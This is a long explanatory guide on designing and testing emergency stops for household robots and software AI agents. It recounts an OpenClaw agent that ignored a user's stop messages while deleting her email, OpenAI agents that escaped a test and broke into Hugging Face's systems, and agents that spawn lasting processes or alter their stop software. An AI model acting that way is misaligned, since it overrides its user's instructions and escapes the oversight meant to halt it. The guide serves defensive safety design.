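- A stop never affects the warranty, a subscription or a safety score.

The drawbacks are that the manufacturer learns less about why people stop its robots and that some people will press the stop button more casually. Both seem worth accepting. The record of what the robot was doing is often more useful than people's reasons, because 20 needless stops at the same point in the same task suggest that the robot is frightening people there.

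### Children, pets and strangers

Children will press the button for fun. A cover or a code would prevent this, but it would also block a child with a real reason to press. A dull stop is better, because children will soon get bored if the robot just clicks and stands still instead of flashing, playing a tune and saying something funny. If a toddler keeps pressing anyway, the owner can run the robot during naps. The manufacturer must not program the robot to ignore the button after several false presses, because the next press may be real.

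Pets are easier to design for because they don't need to use the button. A cat can brush against a control or sit on it, and a dog can chew a remote. Putting the button on a vertical surface and requiring a firm push will prevent most accidental presses, but the designer has to check that a frail person can still operate it. A remote should be kept on a hook or worn on the wrist, not left on the sofa. If a dog destroys a remote that transmits continuously, the robot stops. That is the right outcome, but it will puzzle the owner unless the robot shows that it has lost the signal.

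Strangers stopping a robot is mostly an outdoor problem. If a passer-by stops a mower in a front garden, the owner loses a few minutes. That is acceptable if it means a neighbour can stop the mower when a child is in the way.

Malicious stops are much more serious for someone who depends on the robot. A relative or carer could leave a disabled person stranded by stopping the robot that helps them out of bed. The disabled person needs their own reset control that works once they have checked the robot, and a way to call for help that does not depend on the robot. They can't be allowed to override the stop from a distance, because somebody might be trapped.

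### A restart in six steps

Restarting after an emergency stop should be quick, but nobody should be able to do it by accident. The following sequence adapts the machinery rules to a home robot.

1. **Help anyone who is hurt or trapped.** The button stays down while this happens. People use the manual release, not the motors, to move the robot's limbs.
2. **Look around the robot.** The person checks for hands, hair, pets, spilled liquid and anything the robot is holding or might drop. A display on the robot shows which button someone pressed and what the robot was doing.
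3. **Release the button.** The person twists or pulls it. Nothing moves, and the motors stay without power. If someone has pressed another button elsewhere, the robot identifies it and remains stopped.
4. **Let the robot check itself.** The safety controller tests the button's contacts, the brakes and the switches that cut motor power. The robot also deletes its old destination and any commands still waiting, since the robot at Robot House could set off for its previous destination after a reset.
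5. **Reset.** A permitted person presses a separate button on the robot, from a place where they can see the space around it. The robot shows that it is ready but stays still.
6. **Start.** The person chooses a job. The robot gives a short warning tone and makes its first movements slowly, so that anyone they missed has time to get clear or press stop again.

If the self-check fails, the robot should stay stopped and say in plain words what is wrong. It should do the same if it repeats the movement that led to the stop, because it then needs a repair rather than another restart.

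### Who may reset the robot

Any adult in the household who has practised the reset sequence is a reasonable choice to restart the robot. Young children and visitors should not be able to reset it. The AI, a schedule or a remote operator should not be able to either, because none of them can check the room in person. The owner should also not be able to reset it by phone from the office, because a home camera might show an empty kitchen and miss a toddler sitting against the robot's back.

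The reset therefore needs a lock, such as a short code, a fingerprint or a key kept out of children's reach. Each of these makes a stop slightly more inconvenient. People easily forget a code they use twice a year, and keys get lost. A fingerprint reader may fail with wet hands, which are common in kitchens. Offering two of these methods is probably better than perfecting one.

A babysitter may hesitate to stop a robot that she can't restart. The instructions should tell her that it is fine to leave the robot stopped until the owners come home, and the robot must be able to stand or lie safely for that long. She should also be able to push it out of a doorway by hand. For lesser worries, she can press the pause button and resume the robot herself.

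The hardest case is an adult who lives alone with the robot and can't walk over to it. A reset control on their wheelchair or by their bed may be justified if they can see the whole robot from there. If they can't, someone else has to check the robot, so the supplier should arrange for a person who can come quickly.

### Why releasing the button must not start the robot

A person who twists a button on the robot's body to release the stop is within reach of its arms, so the robot could hit them if the release restarted it. A person releasing a wall button may be in another room and unable to see the robot.

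Someone tidying up could also think the red knob is out of place and pull it back while the person who pressed it is still under the table freeing the cat.

The wiring is another reason to require a separate reset signal. An emergency stop circuit normally carries current, which returns when the button comes back up or when the ends of a loose wire touch again. If that were enough to start the motors, a robot with a bad connection would stop and start at random as it moved. With a separate reset signal, the robot stays still until someone finds the fault. The reset button can also stick, so the safety controller should respond only when someone presses and then releases it. This prevents a permanent reset if a child tapes the button down or a component fails in the pressed position.

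A restart in under a minute is a realistic target, since looking around the robot might take ten seconds, the self-check fifteen and the button presses another ten. If the emergency stop cuts power to the main computer as well as the motors, the computer has to start up again, reconnect to the network and work out where the robot is, which can take several minutes. The designer can leave the computer running if the independent stop path already keeps it from moving anything. The faster restart gives the owner less reason to hesitate before using the stop next time.

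## Stopping an AI agent that acts through software

To stop an AI agent, a person has to find the software that carries out its actions, because there are no motors to cut off. In February 2026, Summer Yue had to do this quickly because her agent was deleting her email. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

### The OpenClaw case

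Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and can instruct through a messaging app. Hers ran on a Mac mini. It had handled a test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her posts and the screenshot that Willison describes give this order of events:

1. Yue pointed the agent at her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".
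2. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Yue says her instruction disappeared at this point.
3. The agent started deleting messages without asking.
4. At 6:00 pm Yue asked it what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent went on running commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old had gone.
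5. She ran to the Mac mini and "killed all the processes on the host", as she later told the agent. That ended the deletions.

IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent then apologised and promised that it would not happen again. A model can produce such a promise whether or not anything has changed, so the promise is not evidence of what caused the episode or whether it will recur. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

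Most of what outsiders know comes from Yue. CoClaw, a small site that follows the software, points out that nobody has published session logs, a full transcript or a postmortem from the developers, so her diagnosis of compaction is plausible but nobody else can check it. The size of the loss is also uncertain. IBTimes UK reports thousands of messages, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary in an incident database, reports hundreds. At least one command in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, so she may have recovered some of them.

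Four messages failed to stop this OpenClaw agent, and broad access doesn't explain why. Elon Musk blamed people who give OpenClaw "root access to their entire life". Such access does let an agent do more damage, but an agent with access to a single mailbox can still empty it.

### The words that would have worked

OpenClaw's code suggests a more specific explanation. The software checks each incoming message for a stop command before the model sees it. According to the code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, this check used to accept only the command "/stop" or a message consisting of exactly one of six words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt). None of Yue's four messages qualifies, including "STOP OPENCLAW", which fails because of its second word.

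If her version worked this way, the software treated her messages as ordinary conversation, and "stop" on its own would probably have ended the run. This is an inference, since the developers' notes do not mention her. The phrases they added include "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". The notes for test release 2026.2.24 also list "do not do that", trailing punctuation and stop words in at least nine other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). That release would recognise all four of her messages except the opening question, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

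The change helps, but the whole message must still match an entry on a list. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, does not include "Stop deleting my emails" or "STOP STOP STOP". It now includes "halt" but not "wait", which was one of the original six entries.

With a strict list, the agent doesn't abort the job when someone writes "stop when you get to June". But the looser rule recommended earlier, which pauses the agent for any short message containing little besides "stop", would also catch "STOP STOP STOP".

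GoClaw's *Panic Stop* documents a similar feature in another agent. Its default list has one entry, "STOP", and the owner can add more or disable the feature. An emergency stop should not have an off setting, because the person who needs it may not be the one who turned it off.

### The model proposes and the program acts

A message that fails the check has to persuade the model, which is much less reliable than a stop command. An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it, and the two work in a loop:

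1. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools.
2. The model returns text, which may propose an action such as a command to search the inbox.
3. The program carries out the action.
4. The program adds the result to the conversation and goes back to the first step.

An ordinary chat message can influence the model only when the program next calls the model. By default, OpenClaw passes on a message sent during a run "at the next model boundary". If the agent is running a script that works through the whole mailbox, that boundary may not come until the script has finished. Another setting holds new messages until the run is over. The "interrupt" setting aborts the run as soon as a message arrives, which is closer to what a frightened user expects, but it then starts a new run.

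A model that receives the message still has to interpret and follow it. "Do not do that" could refer to the last command or to the whole job. A model that takes the narrower reading may try a different command.

An operating system can force-quit the program that carries out the model's proposed actions, as it can any other program. After that, the model's proposals have no effect. In one respect, this makes an agent easier to stop than a humanoid robot, because halting the program doesn't make anything fall over.

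An agent allowed to run any command on a computer can start other programs that keep running after its main program ends. It could also alter the software meant to stop it, and Perez warns that a sufficiently capable system may find a way around an interruption. The stop should therefore run under a separate account or on a separate machine that the agent cannot change, just as a robot's stop circuit is kept separate from its main computer.

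### What a full stop has to cover

An emergency stop for an agent has to do more than end the current run. The table lists six things it has to deal with.

| Part | What can go wrong if the stop misses it | What the stop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation | The model goes on proposing actions | End the request to the model |
| Queued actions | The program works through its backlog | Empty the queue and keep a copy for the report |
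| Helper agents | They carry on without the main agent | Stop every helper, including helpers' own helpers |
| Scheduled jobs | The agent starts again overnight or when an email arrives | Suspend every schedule and trigger |
| Access to accounts | Any surviving program can still use them | Withdraw access to all of them at once |
| Transactions already sent | A payment or message goes through after the stop | List them and try to cancel them |

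**Helper agents** can multiply quickly. By default, an OpenClaw agent can have five ordinary helpers active at once, and helpers can start their own, down to five levels. These limits allow 3,905 helpers in principle, though a home computer would struggle long before that.

OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* describes which commands stop an agent's helpers (sub-agents). Typing "/stop" in the main chat aborts the current work, clears the queue and cancels the active helpers at every level. OpenClaw then reports how many it stopped and how many it failed to stop, and treats an incomplete cancellation as an error. Other software should do the same. But one of the abort commands available to programmers leaves the helpers running, so a button marked "Stop" could do much less than "/stop" if it sends that command.

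Commands that the agent has deliberately started in the background also keep running after "/stop". To end one, the user has to ask the agent to kill it, so the stop depends on the model again.

Restarting the program can bring work back too. OpenClaw resumes helpers that a restart interrupted, even if someone killed the program, as long as it can confirm that the person who started them still has the authority to do so. It does not resume helpers that were explicitly stopped. If someone today ended every process without sending "/stop", as Yue did, the deletions might resume when they reopened the program. They should remove the agent's access to the mailbox before reopening it.

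**Scheduled jobs** cause the same problem more slowly. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, users pause or delete a scheduled task from its own panel, and some tasks start in response to an event such as an incoming message. Closing an app may only postpone the work. In February 2026, Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork skipped scheduled tasks while the app was closed and ran them when the user reopened it, as Willison noted.

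Account access settings are easy to misunderstand because they have similar names. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that app permissions determine when ChatGPT asks before acting. Changing a permission doesn't disconnect the app or revoke its existing access. To revoke access, the user has to disconnect the account, and OpenAI warns that other connected accounts can remain active. Someone who has connected an email account, a calendar, a shop and a bank would have to disconnect all four while the agent is running.

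Nothing can reliably recall a transaction once an agent has sent it. GoClaw lists network requests already sent among the limits of its panic stop, and this limit applies to any agent.

Perez proposes a law that would require a working stop at every point from which someone could halt an agent. For a consumer product, those points include the user's device, the provider's servers and the connected accounts. Having several stops helps if one fails, but the owner should be able to trigger them all with one button.

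### How much is lost on the way to the computer

The loss from a slow stop is easy to estimate:

items lost = items deleted per second × seconds until the stop takes effect

Timestamps on Yue's messages show that about three minutes passed between her first question and her last attempt to stop the agent. If she took another minute to run to the Mac mini and end the processes, the total was about four minutes, or 240 seconds. At five deletions a second, the agent would have deleted 5 × 240 = 1,200 messages in that time. The table compares this total with a stop that works from the phone within five seconds and with going straight to the computer.

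| Deletion rate | Stop on the phone (5 seconds) | Straight to the computer (1 minute) | Phone messages first (4 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 5 | 60 | 240 |
| 5 per second | 25 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 20 per second | 100 | 1,200 | 4,800 |

None of these figures includes the time before the user notices. A user who is asleep could lose the whole mailbox at any of these rates. Helpers multiply the rate, so five helpers each deleting five messages a second would delete 6,000 in four minutes.

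Both reports of Yue's loss are compatible with this calculation. Deleting a few hundred messages in four minutes would require one to four deletions a second, and deleting 2,000 would require about eight.

Designers have more control over how fast an agent acts than over how long it takes to stop it. If the program requires new approval after every 20 deletions, the user can lose at most 20 messages without agreeing to it, however far away the computer is. Like a speed limit on a robot, this requirement limits the damage the agent can do before the user intervenes.

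The program has to enforce the limit. Yue told the agent to ask for her approval, but that instruction was a sentence in the conversation, and compaction could remove it. A rule in the program's code would have survived. But people who see too many approval requests start agreeing without reading them, so the program should ask only before bulk deletions, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

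### A sequence for stopping

A good stop takes one press from the user and then works through four steps.

The program first halts new actions by blocking the model's access to its tools. It starts here because this step happens on a machine the provider or owner controls and can take well under a second. An action already under way needs more care. If the agent is moving photographs by copying them and then deleting the originals, the stop must prevent the deletion unless the copies are complete. The simplest way to guarantee this is to make the agent always confirm every copy before it deletes anything, whether or not somebody presses stop.

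**Withdrawing access** takes longer because other companies' servers have to respond. Some services also issue digital keys that keep working until they expire, which may be an hour later. A better design puts a small separate program between the agent and the accounts. That program holds the keys and makes the requests for the agent, so it can cut the agent off from every account at once by refusing its requests.

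Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI's Dots can sign in to websites through ChatGPT's own password manager or 1Password. Locking the password manager does not necessarily end a session that the agent has already opened, so the stop also has to sign the agent out.

After a stop, the software should use the program's log to report which actions were done, which were not, and which have an unknown result. If the connection fails just after the agent submits a payment, the log may show the request but no reply. The software should mark that payment as uncertain and check with the bank rather than retry, because retrying could mean paying twice. It should also keep the log, since the owner may need it to get a refund.

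**After a stop, the software should offer to undo the agent's actions.** It can restore files from the trash, bring back an earlier version of a document or cancel an order that has not shipped. It should let the person choose which actions to undo, because some of the deletions may have been correct and restoring everything can cause new problems. Ordinary code should do the restoring, because the agent would need the access that the stop has just removed.

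Much of a stop's usefulness depends on choices made before anything goes wrong. If an agent moves mail to the trash instead of deleting it permanently, the owner has time to recover it. A sent email cannot reliably be recalled, but a 60-second delay before sending gives the owner time to stop it.

### What current products document

Yue could run to the computer her agent was running on, but the newest consumer agents run on their providers' machines, which their owners can't physically reach. Each of OpenAI's Dots agents gets its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Meta's Muse has a virtual machine for each user, according to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026).

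Closing the app doesn't stop Muse, Meta's AI agent. Users can ask it to look for a gift, then close the app while it compares options, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). The agent must get the user's approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card.

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes Dots as "always-on" and covers permissions and approvals under the heading "You're always in control". Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet also need the user's approval. These checks are valuable because they work before money leaves the account, even if nobody is watching. But a purchase check doesn't stop an agent from rearranging a calendar or sending embarrassing messages.

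People address Anthropic's Claude Tag by mentioning it in a chat thread. Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* lists exact words, each beginning with an exclamation mark, that trigger a set action instead of an ordinary reply from the model, such as restarting a stuck session or muting a thread. People don't have to persuade the model, but they do have to remember the words. An assessor should also check whether muting a thread stops the work or only the replies.

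| Product | Where it runs | Documented ways to halt or limit it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The owner's computer | "/stop" or a listed phrase; ending the program | Background commands; helpers that resume after a restart |
| Dots | A cloud computer for each dot | Approval of Wallet purchases; disconnecting accounts in ChatGPT | Accounts that stay connected |
| Muse | A virtual machine for each user | Approval of each purchase | Work that continues after the app closes |
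| Cowork | An app on the user's computer | Closing the app holds scheduled tasks | Missed tasks that run on reopening (February 2026) |
| Claude Tag | Chat threads | Fixed commands to restart a session or mute a thread | Exact wording |

The documentation for cloud agents is scattered. *ChatGPT*, the index of OpenAI's help centre, lists separate articles on managing a dot's tasks and controls, on when a dot needs approval, and on scheduled tasks, app permissions and connected accounts. A user in a hurry needs all of this on one screen. *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports very little learning curve in getting started, and stopping an agent should be as easy to learn.

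Until it is, owners of cloud agents should know how to remove the agent's access through the accounts it uses, which is the closest they can come to unplugging it. An email provider's security settings usually list the apps that can read the account, and removing the agent there works even if its own app has frozen.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition, contains the broadest survey of stop features. It covers 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, before Dots and Muse existed. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others had no documented stop even though they act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the workflow tool n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

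Browser agents gave users particularly little control. Users of Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet could not easily step in once they had sent a request. Many products would also give users little detail about what the agent had done before a stop, since only ten of the 30 show a detailed trace of the agent's actions.

Staufer and colleagues based these figures on public information and did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30, so some agents may have undocumented stops. The 20 also include agents that can only be paused. Even a documented stop may not help much in practice. OpenClaw's documentation already described "/stop" before the agent began emptying Yue's inbox.

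### Who may stop an agent

Suppose an agent has switched on the oven for dinner and set it far too high. The only person in the kitchen is a seven-year-old who has no account or phone and doesn't know that an agent is involved. A rule that only the owner may stop the agent would leave this child unable to stop it.

It would also be dangerous for an agent to obey anyone who told it to stop. A stranger could shut it down with a text message or a line in an email that the agent reads, and one attacker could stop thousands of agents this way. People who rely on an agent to pay their rent or remind them to take their medicine could miss a payment or a dose.

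The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the child needs to stop the oven, not the agent. Turning the oven's knob to off should cut the heat whatever the agent is doing, and the agent must not be able to turn the oven back on until an adult allows it. Every device that an agent can control needs a manual override like this.

An emergency stop can also require physical presence instead of an account, as an escalator's stop button does. Only someone nearby can press the button, which limits abuse without identifying anyone. A household agent could have a similar button, on a smart speaker or a shared tablet, that suspends it without a password. A visitor could still press it as a prank, but only while in the house.

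Stop commands sent remotely need some proof of identity. According to All Things How, OpenClaw ignores "/stop" from senders who are not on the owner's list. This prevents strangers from stopping the agent, but a husband who sees his wife's agent misbehaving in a group chat may also type "/stop" to no effect. The agent's software should at least alert the owner when it rejects a stop request, and limit how often it sends these alerts so that nobody can use them to pester the owner.

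An agent may be harming people outside the household. Someone who receives 50 messages from a stranger's agent should be able to end them by replying "stop". This needs no access to the agent's other work, so it gives an attacker very little. But it can be hard to tell that an agent is involved. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose this by default, and only seven publish stable technical identifiers that a website can check.

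Organisations can sometimes protect themselves from an AI agent without knowing where it came from. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A private individual has no security team and must rely on the blocking tools of email providers, banks and phone companies.

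The provider can also stop an agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face incident. An AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Pausing by default is a good choice because staff who are still undecided must stop the agent. But an agent deleting five emails a second could delete 9,000 in half an hour, so the owner also needs a way to stop it.

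A provider's stop can also be far too broad. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Providers need to be able to halt one user's agent, or one faulty feature, without disabling other users' agents.

The following allocation gives each person enough power to prevent the harm they are likely to see.

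| Who | What they can stop | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the room | The connected device, and the agent through a shared button | To be there |
| The owner | Everything | Any signed-in device, or a backup code kept on paper |
| A second person the owner chooses | Everything | Their own device |
| Someone the agent contacts | Messages to themselves | To reply "stop" |
| The provider | One user's agent, or more in a wider emergency | Signs of serious harm |

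Only the owner should normally be able to restore the agent's access. The owner must also be able to replace the second person, who may turn out to be a bad choice, for example after a separation. Although a robot should not record who pressed its button, the agent's log should show which account sent a remote stop, so that the owner can tell a worried friend from an intruder.

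## Testing the stop with untrained people

Without published measurements from real homes, a manufacturer has to test its own stop control. Its engineers make poor test subjects because they already know where the button is and what it does.

### What the older experiments left out

Collins and Fukaya both timed people, but neither set out to learn what an untrained person would do. Collins told his twelve young men that the robot was newly installed and malfunctioned often, and had them practise twenty stops before he timed their hand movements. His results therefore leave out the time people need to notice a malfunction and decide to act.

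Fukaya included older people and timed the whole response. But his participants knew that the robot would start moving, knew what to do when it did, and never had to wait long. He acknowledged that real work is different because people are bad at watching for a fault that may never come. He noted that factories slip defective items into inspection work to keep inspectors alert. People whose robots have worked without trouble for eight months have had no similar practice.

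### A procedure for a home robot

The best official model comes from medicine, where patients and relatives often use equipment with little training. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026) gives the US regulator's guidance on testing a device with the people who will use it. The August 2026 revision mostly updated terminology and left the 2016 advice on such tests essentially unchanged, according to *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (Emergo by UL, 2026). The guidance is not binding and does not cover household robots, but most of it is easy to apply to them, and the following procedure adapts it.

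1. **Recruit five groups of at least 15 people.** These are owners, visitors, adults over 70, children aged 8 to 10, and people whose disabilities affect how they see, hear, reach or press. The manufacturer's employees should not take part.
2. **Prepare each group as real life would.** Owners go through the normal setup, including its practice stop, and return a month later. Visitors get no instructions. The manual lies where a household might keep it, and nobody points it out.
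3. **Give people something else to do.** The participant sorts post in a furnished room while the robot does chores. The assessor leaves and watches by camera.
4. **Stage one fault** at a random moment between 20 and 40 minutes later. For example, the robot starts pushing plastic cups off a table and doesn't stop.
5. **Ask for a stop if none comes.** After 60 seconds, the assessor asks the participant over a loudspeaker to stop the robot.
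6. **Ask what the robot will do next,** before revealing whether the stop worked.
7. **Interview the participant.** FDA recommends neutral, open questions, such as what was confusing and how a particular mistake came about.

The loudspeaker request lets testers distinguish two problems that look identical on video. A participant who then presses the button at once knew how to stop the robot but had not noticed the malfunction or had not felt entitled to act. If the participant has to search for a control, the design is at fault.

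Each person should face the surprise only once. The FDA recommends a single test session per person for public defibrillators, because nobody gets a second attempt in a real emergency. It also rules out asking people to think aloud during the test, since people don't do that in real life.

The assessor should decide beforehand what counts as success and then record:

| What to record | What a bad result suggests |
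|---|---|
| The first action the person tries | The control doesn't match people's habits |
| Time from the start of the fault to that action | The fault is hard to notice, or people hesitate |
| Time from that action until all motion ceases | The control is hard to find or use, or the robot stops slowly |
| Presses that have no effect | The button is too stiff or ignores short presses |
| Whether the person knows the stop worked | The confirmation signal is unclear |

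Testers should also record near misses, such as when someone reaches for the moving arm before finding the button. They should measure the robot's distance from the person twice, once when the person presses the button and once when the robot has stopped. Gao and colleagues used only the second distance, which is the one that matters for injury, but the difference between the two shows how much of the problem is the robot's braking.

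Asking people what the robot will do next reveals failures that timings miss. In *Somatic Safety*, for example, the button operator felt doubt after a successful press. She later suggested practising in advance to get the feel of the button, but a visitor cannot do that.

Even a good version of this test is somewhat artificial. Some people will guess that the fault is staged, so the assessor should ask in the interview when they first suspected it and report their results separately. Others may hesitate because only plastic cups are at stake. The test is therefore a better guide to which control people try than to how fast they would act if the robot were hurting someone.

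### Limits on surprise

Asking participants to consent to a specific surprise would spoil it, so researchers usually withhold that detail and explain it afterwards. For *RFM-HRI* (2026), people gave informed consent to work with a robotic hospital cart, but the researchers did not tell them that it might misbehave. The consent form for a stop test can truthfully say that the assessor will explain some of the test's purpose only at the end.

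*It was Tragic* (2025) describes useful precautions from a study in which people switched off an expressive robot arm. Participants could withdraw at any time without penalty. The researcher told them the arm might overheat, a harmless false reason for switching it off, and explained the real purpose afterwards. The researcher also invited them to share a recent happy experience to offset any distress.

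A stop test needs stricter limits because the robot appears to malfunction:

- An ethics committee approves the plan first.
- The fault never threatens the participant, and nobody pretends to be hurt.
- The robot moves slowly and with little force, because people will probably put their hands in its way, as they did with the coffee robot.
- A second assessor holds a separate stop that the engineers have already tested.
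- People for whom a fright could be medically dangerous do not take part in the surprise version.
- The assessor explains the deception immediately and lets people withdraw their data.

Children need more protection. *Calling for Backup* (2026) tested 59 children aged 8 to 10 with a robot that made successive errors. Confusion peaked after the second error, and by the third, frustration had become the most common reaction. One staged fault per child is therefore a sensible limit. A parent should know exactly what will happen and watch throughout, and the child should agree to take part and be free to leave.

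The assessor shouldn't surprise children under 8. Instead, the assessor can tell them that the robot is about to do something silly and invite them to stop it. This shows whether a six-year-old can find and press the button, but not whether they would think to press it without being asked. A manufacturer that has tested only children aged 8 to 10 shouldn't claim that younger children can use the stop.

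No acceptable experiment can show how people behave when a robot is crushing somebody's hand, so incident reports will remain important even after good testing.

### How many people to test

Suppose a fraction p of all visitors would fail to stop the robot. The chance that nobody fails in a test of n visitors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

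p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 people, the upper bound is 18%. So a manufacturer could watch 15 visitors stop the robot without difficulty and still sell a product that nearly one visitor in five can't stop. The table shows the upper bound for larger tests and how a single failure changes it.

| People tested | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 28% |
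| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 93 | 3% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

FDA's minimum of 15 people per group is for tests meant to find design faults, and FDA says explicitly that these tests are not meant to measure how often people make a given error. The guidance cites Faulkner's (2003) study of 60 software users, in which random samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%. Samples of five found 86% on average, but as little as 55%.

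A test with 15 people will usually reveal a common problem, but it can easily miss a rarer one. If 5% of visitors would press the wrong thing, there is a 46% chance that none of the 15 does. The FDA warns that such figures depend on assumptions that real products don't satisfy, such as everyone being equally likely to run into a given problem.

A sensible plan is for the manufacturer to test 15 people from each group, fix what goes wrong and test the changed parts again. Once the design is final, it would test 59 new visitors, because visitors are the least prepared adults in the house.

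Pooling the groups does not lower the upper bound on the failure rate for any single group. If all 75 people in five groups of 15 succeed, the bound is about 4% for the whole mixture but still 18% for the disabled participants alone. Bringing it below 5% for every group would take 295 people.

If all 59 visitors must succeed, a product that only 1% of visitors fail to stop still has a 45% chance of failing the test. A manufacturer can instead plan for 93 visitors and allow one failure, which gives the same 5% bound and raises that product's chance of passing from 55% to 76%. The manufacturer must choose between these plans before the test starts, and must not repeat a failed test on an unchanged product, because a second attempt roughly doubles the chance that a bad design passes by luck.

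The same reasoning applies to how long people take to use the stop. In a test with 59 people, there is a 95% chance that the slowest person takes longer than 95% of all visitors would. With 15 people, that chance is only 54%. The slowest time in a large test is therefore a better basis for a safety distance than the average.

### What defibrillator studies can teach

Makers of public defibrillators also have to design for a frightened stranger. CBS News reported on a study in the journal *Circulation* in which 15 sixth-graders used a defibrillator in an average of 90 seconds, almost as efficiently as paramedics.

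This is encouraging but limited evidence that children can operate a well-designed emergency device. The children were not entirely untrained, because they first received brief instructions on removing and placing the electrode pads. They also knew they were there to use a defibrillator, whereas a child at home has to realise that the robot needs stopping. Even if none of the 15 had failed, the true failure rate could still have been 18%.

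Even a little instruction can improve people's performance. In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005) tested 236 first-week medical students before and after brief general instructions on defibrillators. As the title indicates, the students did better afterwards. An assessor who mentions the red button while showing a visitor round, even in passing, therefore spoils the test.

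In *Impact of different methods to activate the pediatric mode*, Hansen, Løfgren and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 90 adults to one of three defibrillators, which they had to switch to child mode by changing the electrodes, inserting a key or pressing a button. A robot maker could compare a body button, a wall button and a wristband in the same way, but would need a larger trial to detect moderate differences. It would need about 75 people per design to have an 80% chance of telling a control that 95% of people use correctly from one that 80% do.

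### Breaking the robot on purpose

Engineers should test the stop under faults before any outside participant enters the room, because the participants' safety depends on it.

| Test | How to run it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen main computer | Halt the computer while the arm is moving, then press each emergency stop | Motor power goes off within the backup timer's limit, and restarting the computer doesn't clear the stop |
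| Lost connection | Block the remote's signal, then separately switch off the home router | Losing the remote's signal stops the robot, and losing the router leaves every emergency stop working |
| Dying remote | Replace the battery with an adjustable supply and lower the voltage slowly | The remote warns early, and the robot stops when the signal fails |
| Stop in mid-step | Trigger stops at evenly spaced points in the walking cycle | The robot finishes its step, halts and lowers itself without falling |
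| Stop under load | Use the heaviest permitted load with the arm stretched out, then a pan of water | The robot doesn't tip over, drop the load or throw it |
| Repeated reset | Stop the robot on its way somewhere, then reset it | It stays still until someone gives a new start command |

The trials planned by Ding and colleagues are a useful template. The researchers recommend recording the electrical signals and high-speed video against a shared clock, so the assessor can see whether a delay comes from the electronics or from the robot's legs.

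Random timing is a poor way to test the stop on a walking robot. If the robot is vulnerable to falling during one-tenth of each step, 20 stops at random moments have a 12% chance of missing that tenth. Engineers should instead divide the step into ten parts and trigger six stops in each. Sixty stops without a fall would put the overall fall rate below 5%, but the rate in the worst part could still be as high as 39%, because it was tested only six times. The engineers should therefore find the part with the longest stopping time and run another 59 trials in it.

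Freezing the computer that balances a humanoid will probably make the robot fall. Engineers should test this over mats, with a slack safety harness and nobody nearby, and film where the robot lands. Even though the fall is predictable, the manufacturer needs the test to learn how far the body and arms reach on the way down.

### Counting what an agent does after the stop

An agent's equivalent of stopping distance is the number of actions it completes after someone presses stop. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) sets the criterion that nothing more from a run may take effect once the user sees that the agent has stopped. In its tests of software for building agents, some tools kept running after a cancellation, and some actions took effect after their time limit had expired.

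The screen can show that a command has stopped when it is still running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes an interruption of a 30-second command. The program immediately reported the command as aborted, but the command finished its work in all three trials.

An assessor therefore needs two counts. The first is the number of actions the agent takes between the press and the appearance of the word "Stopped", which shows how fast the stop is and should be very small. The second is the number of actions it takes after "Stopped" appears, which should be zero. Both counts should come from the test mailbox or shop, not from the agent's account. Events should carry sequence numbers, because two events can have the same timestamp, even to the millisecond.

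**When to press stop** matters as much for an AI agent as for a walking robot. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) first let an agent run without interruption, then repeated the run and interrupted it 60% of the way through. They were testing changed instructions, but the method also works for stops, and an assessor can add interruptions near the start and the end. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends stopping an agent while it is writing, using a tool, waiting for approval or waiting to retry.

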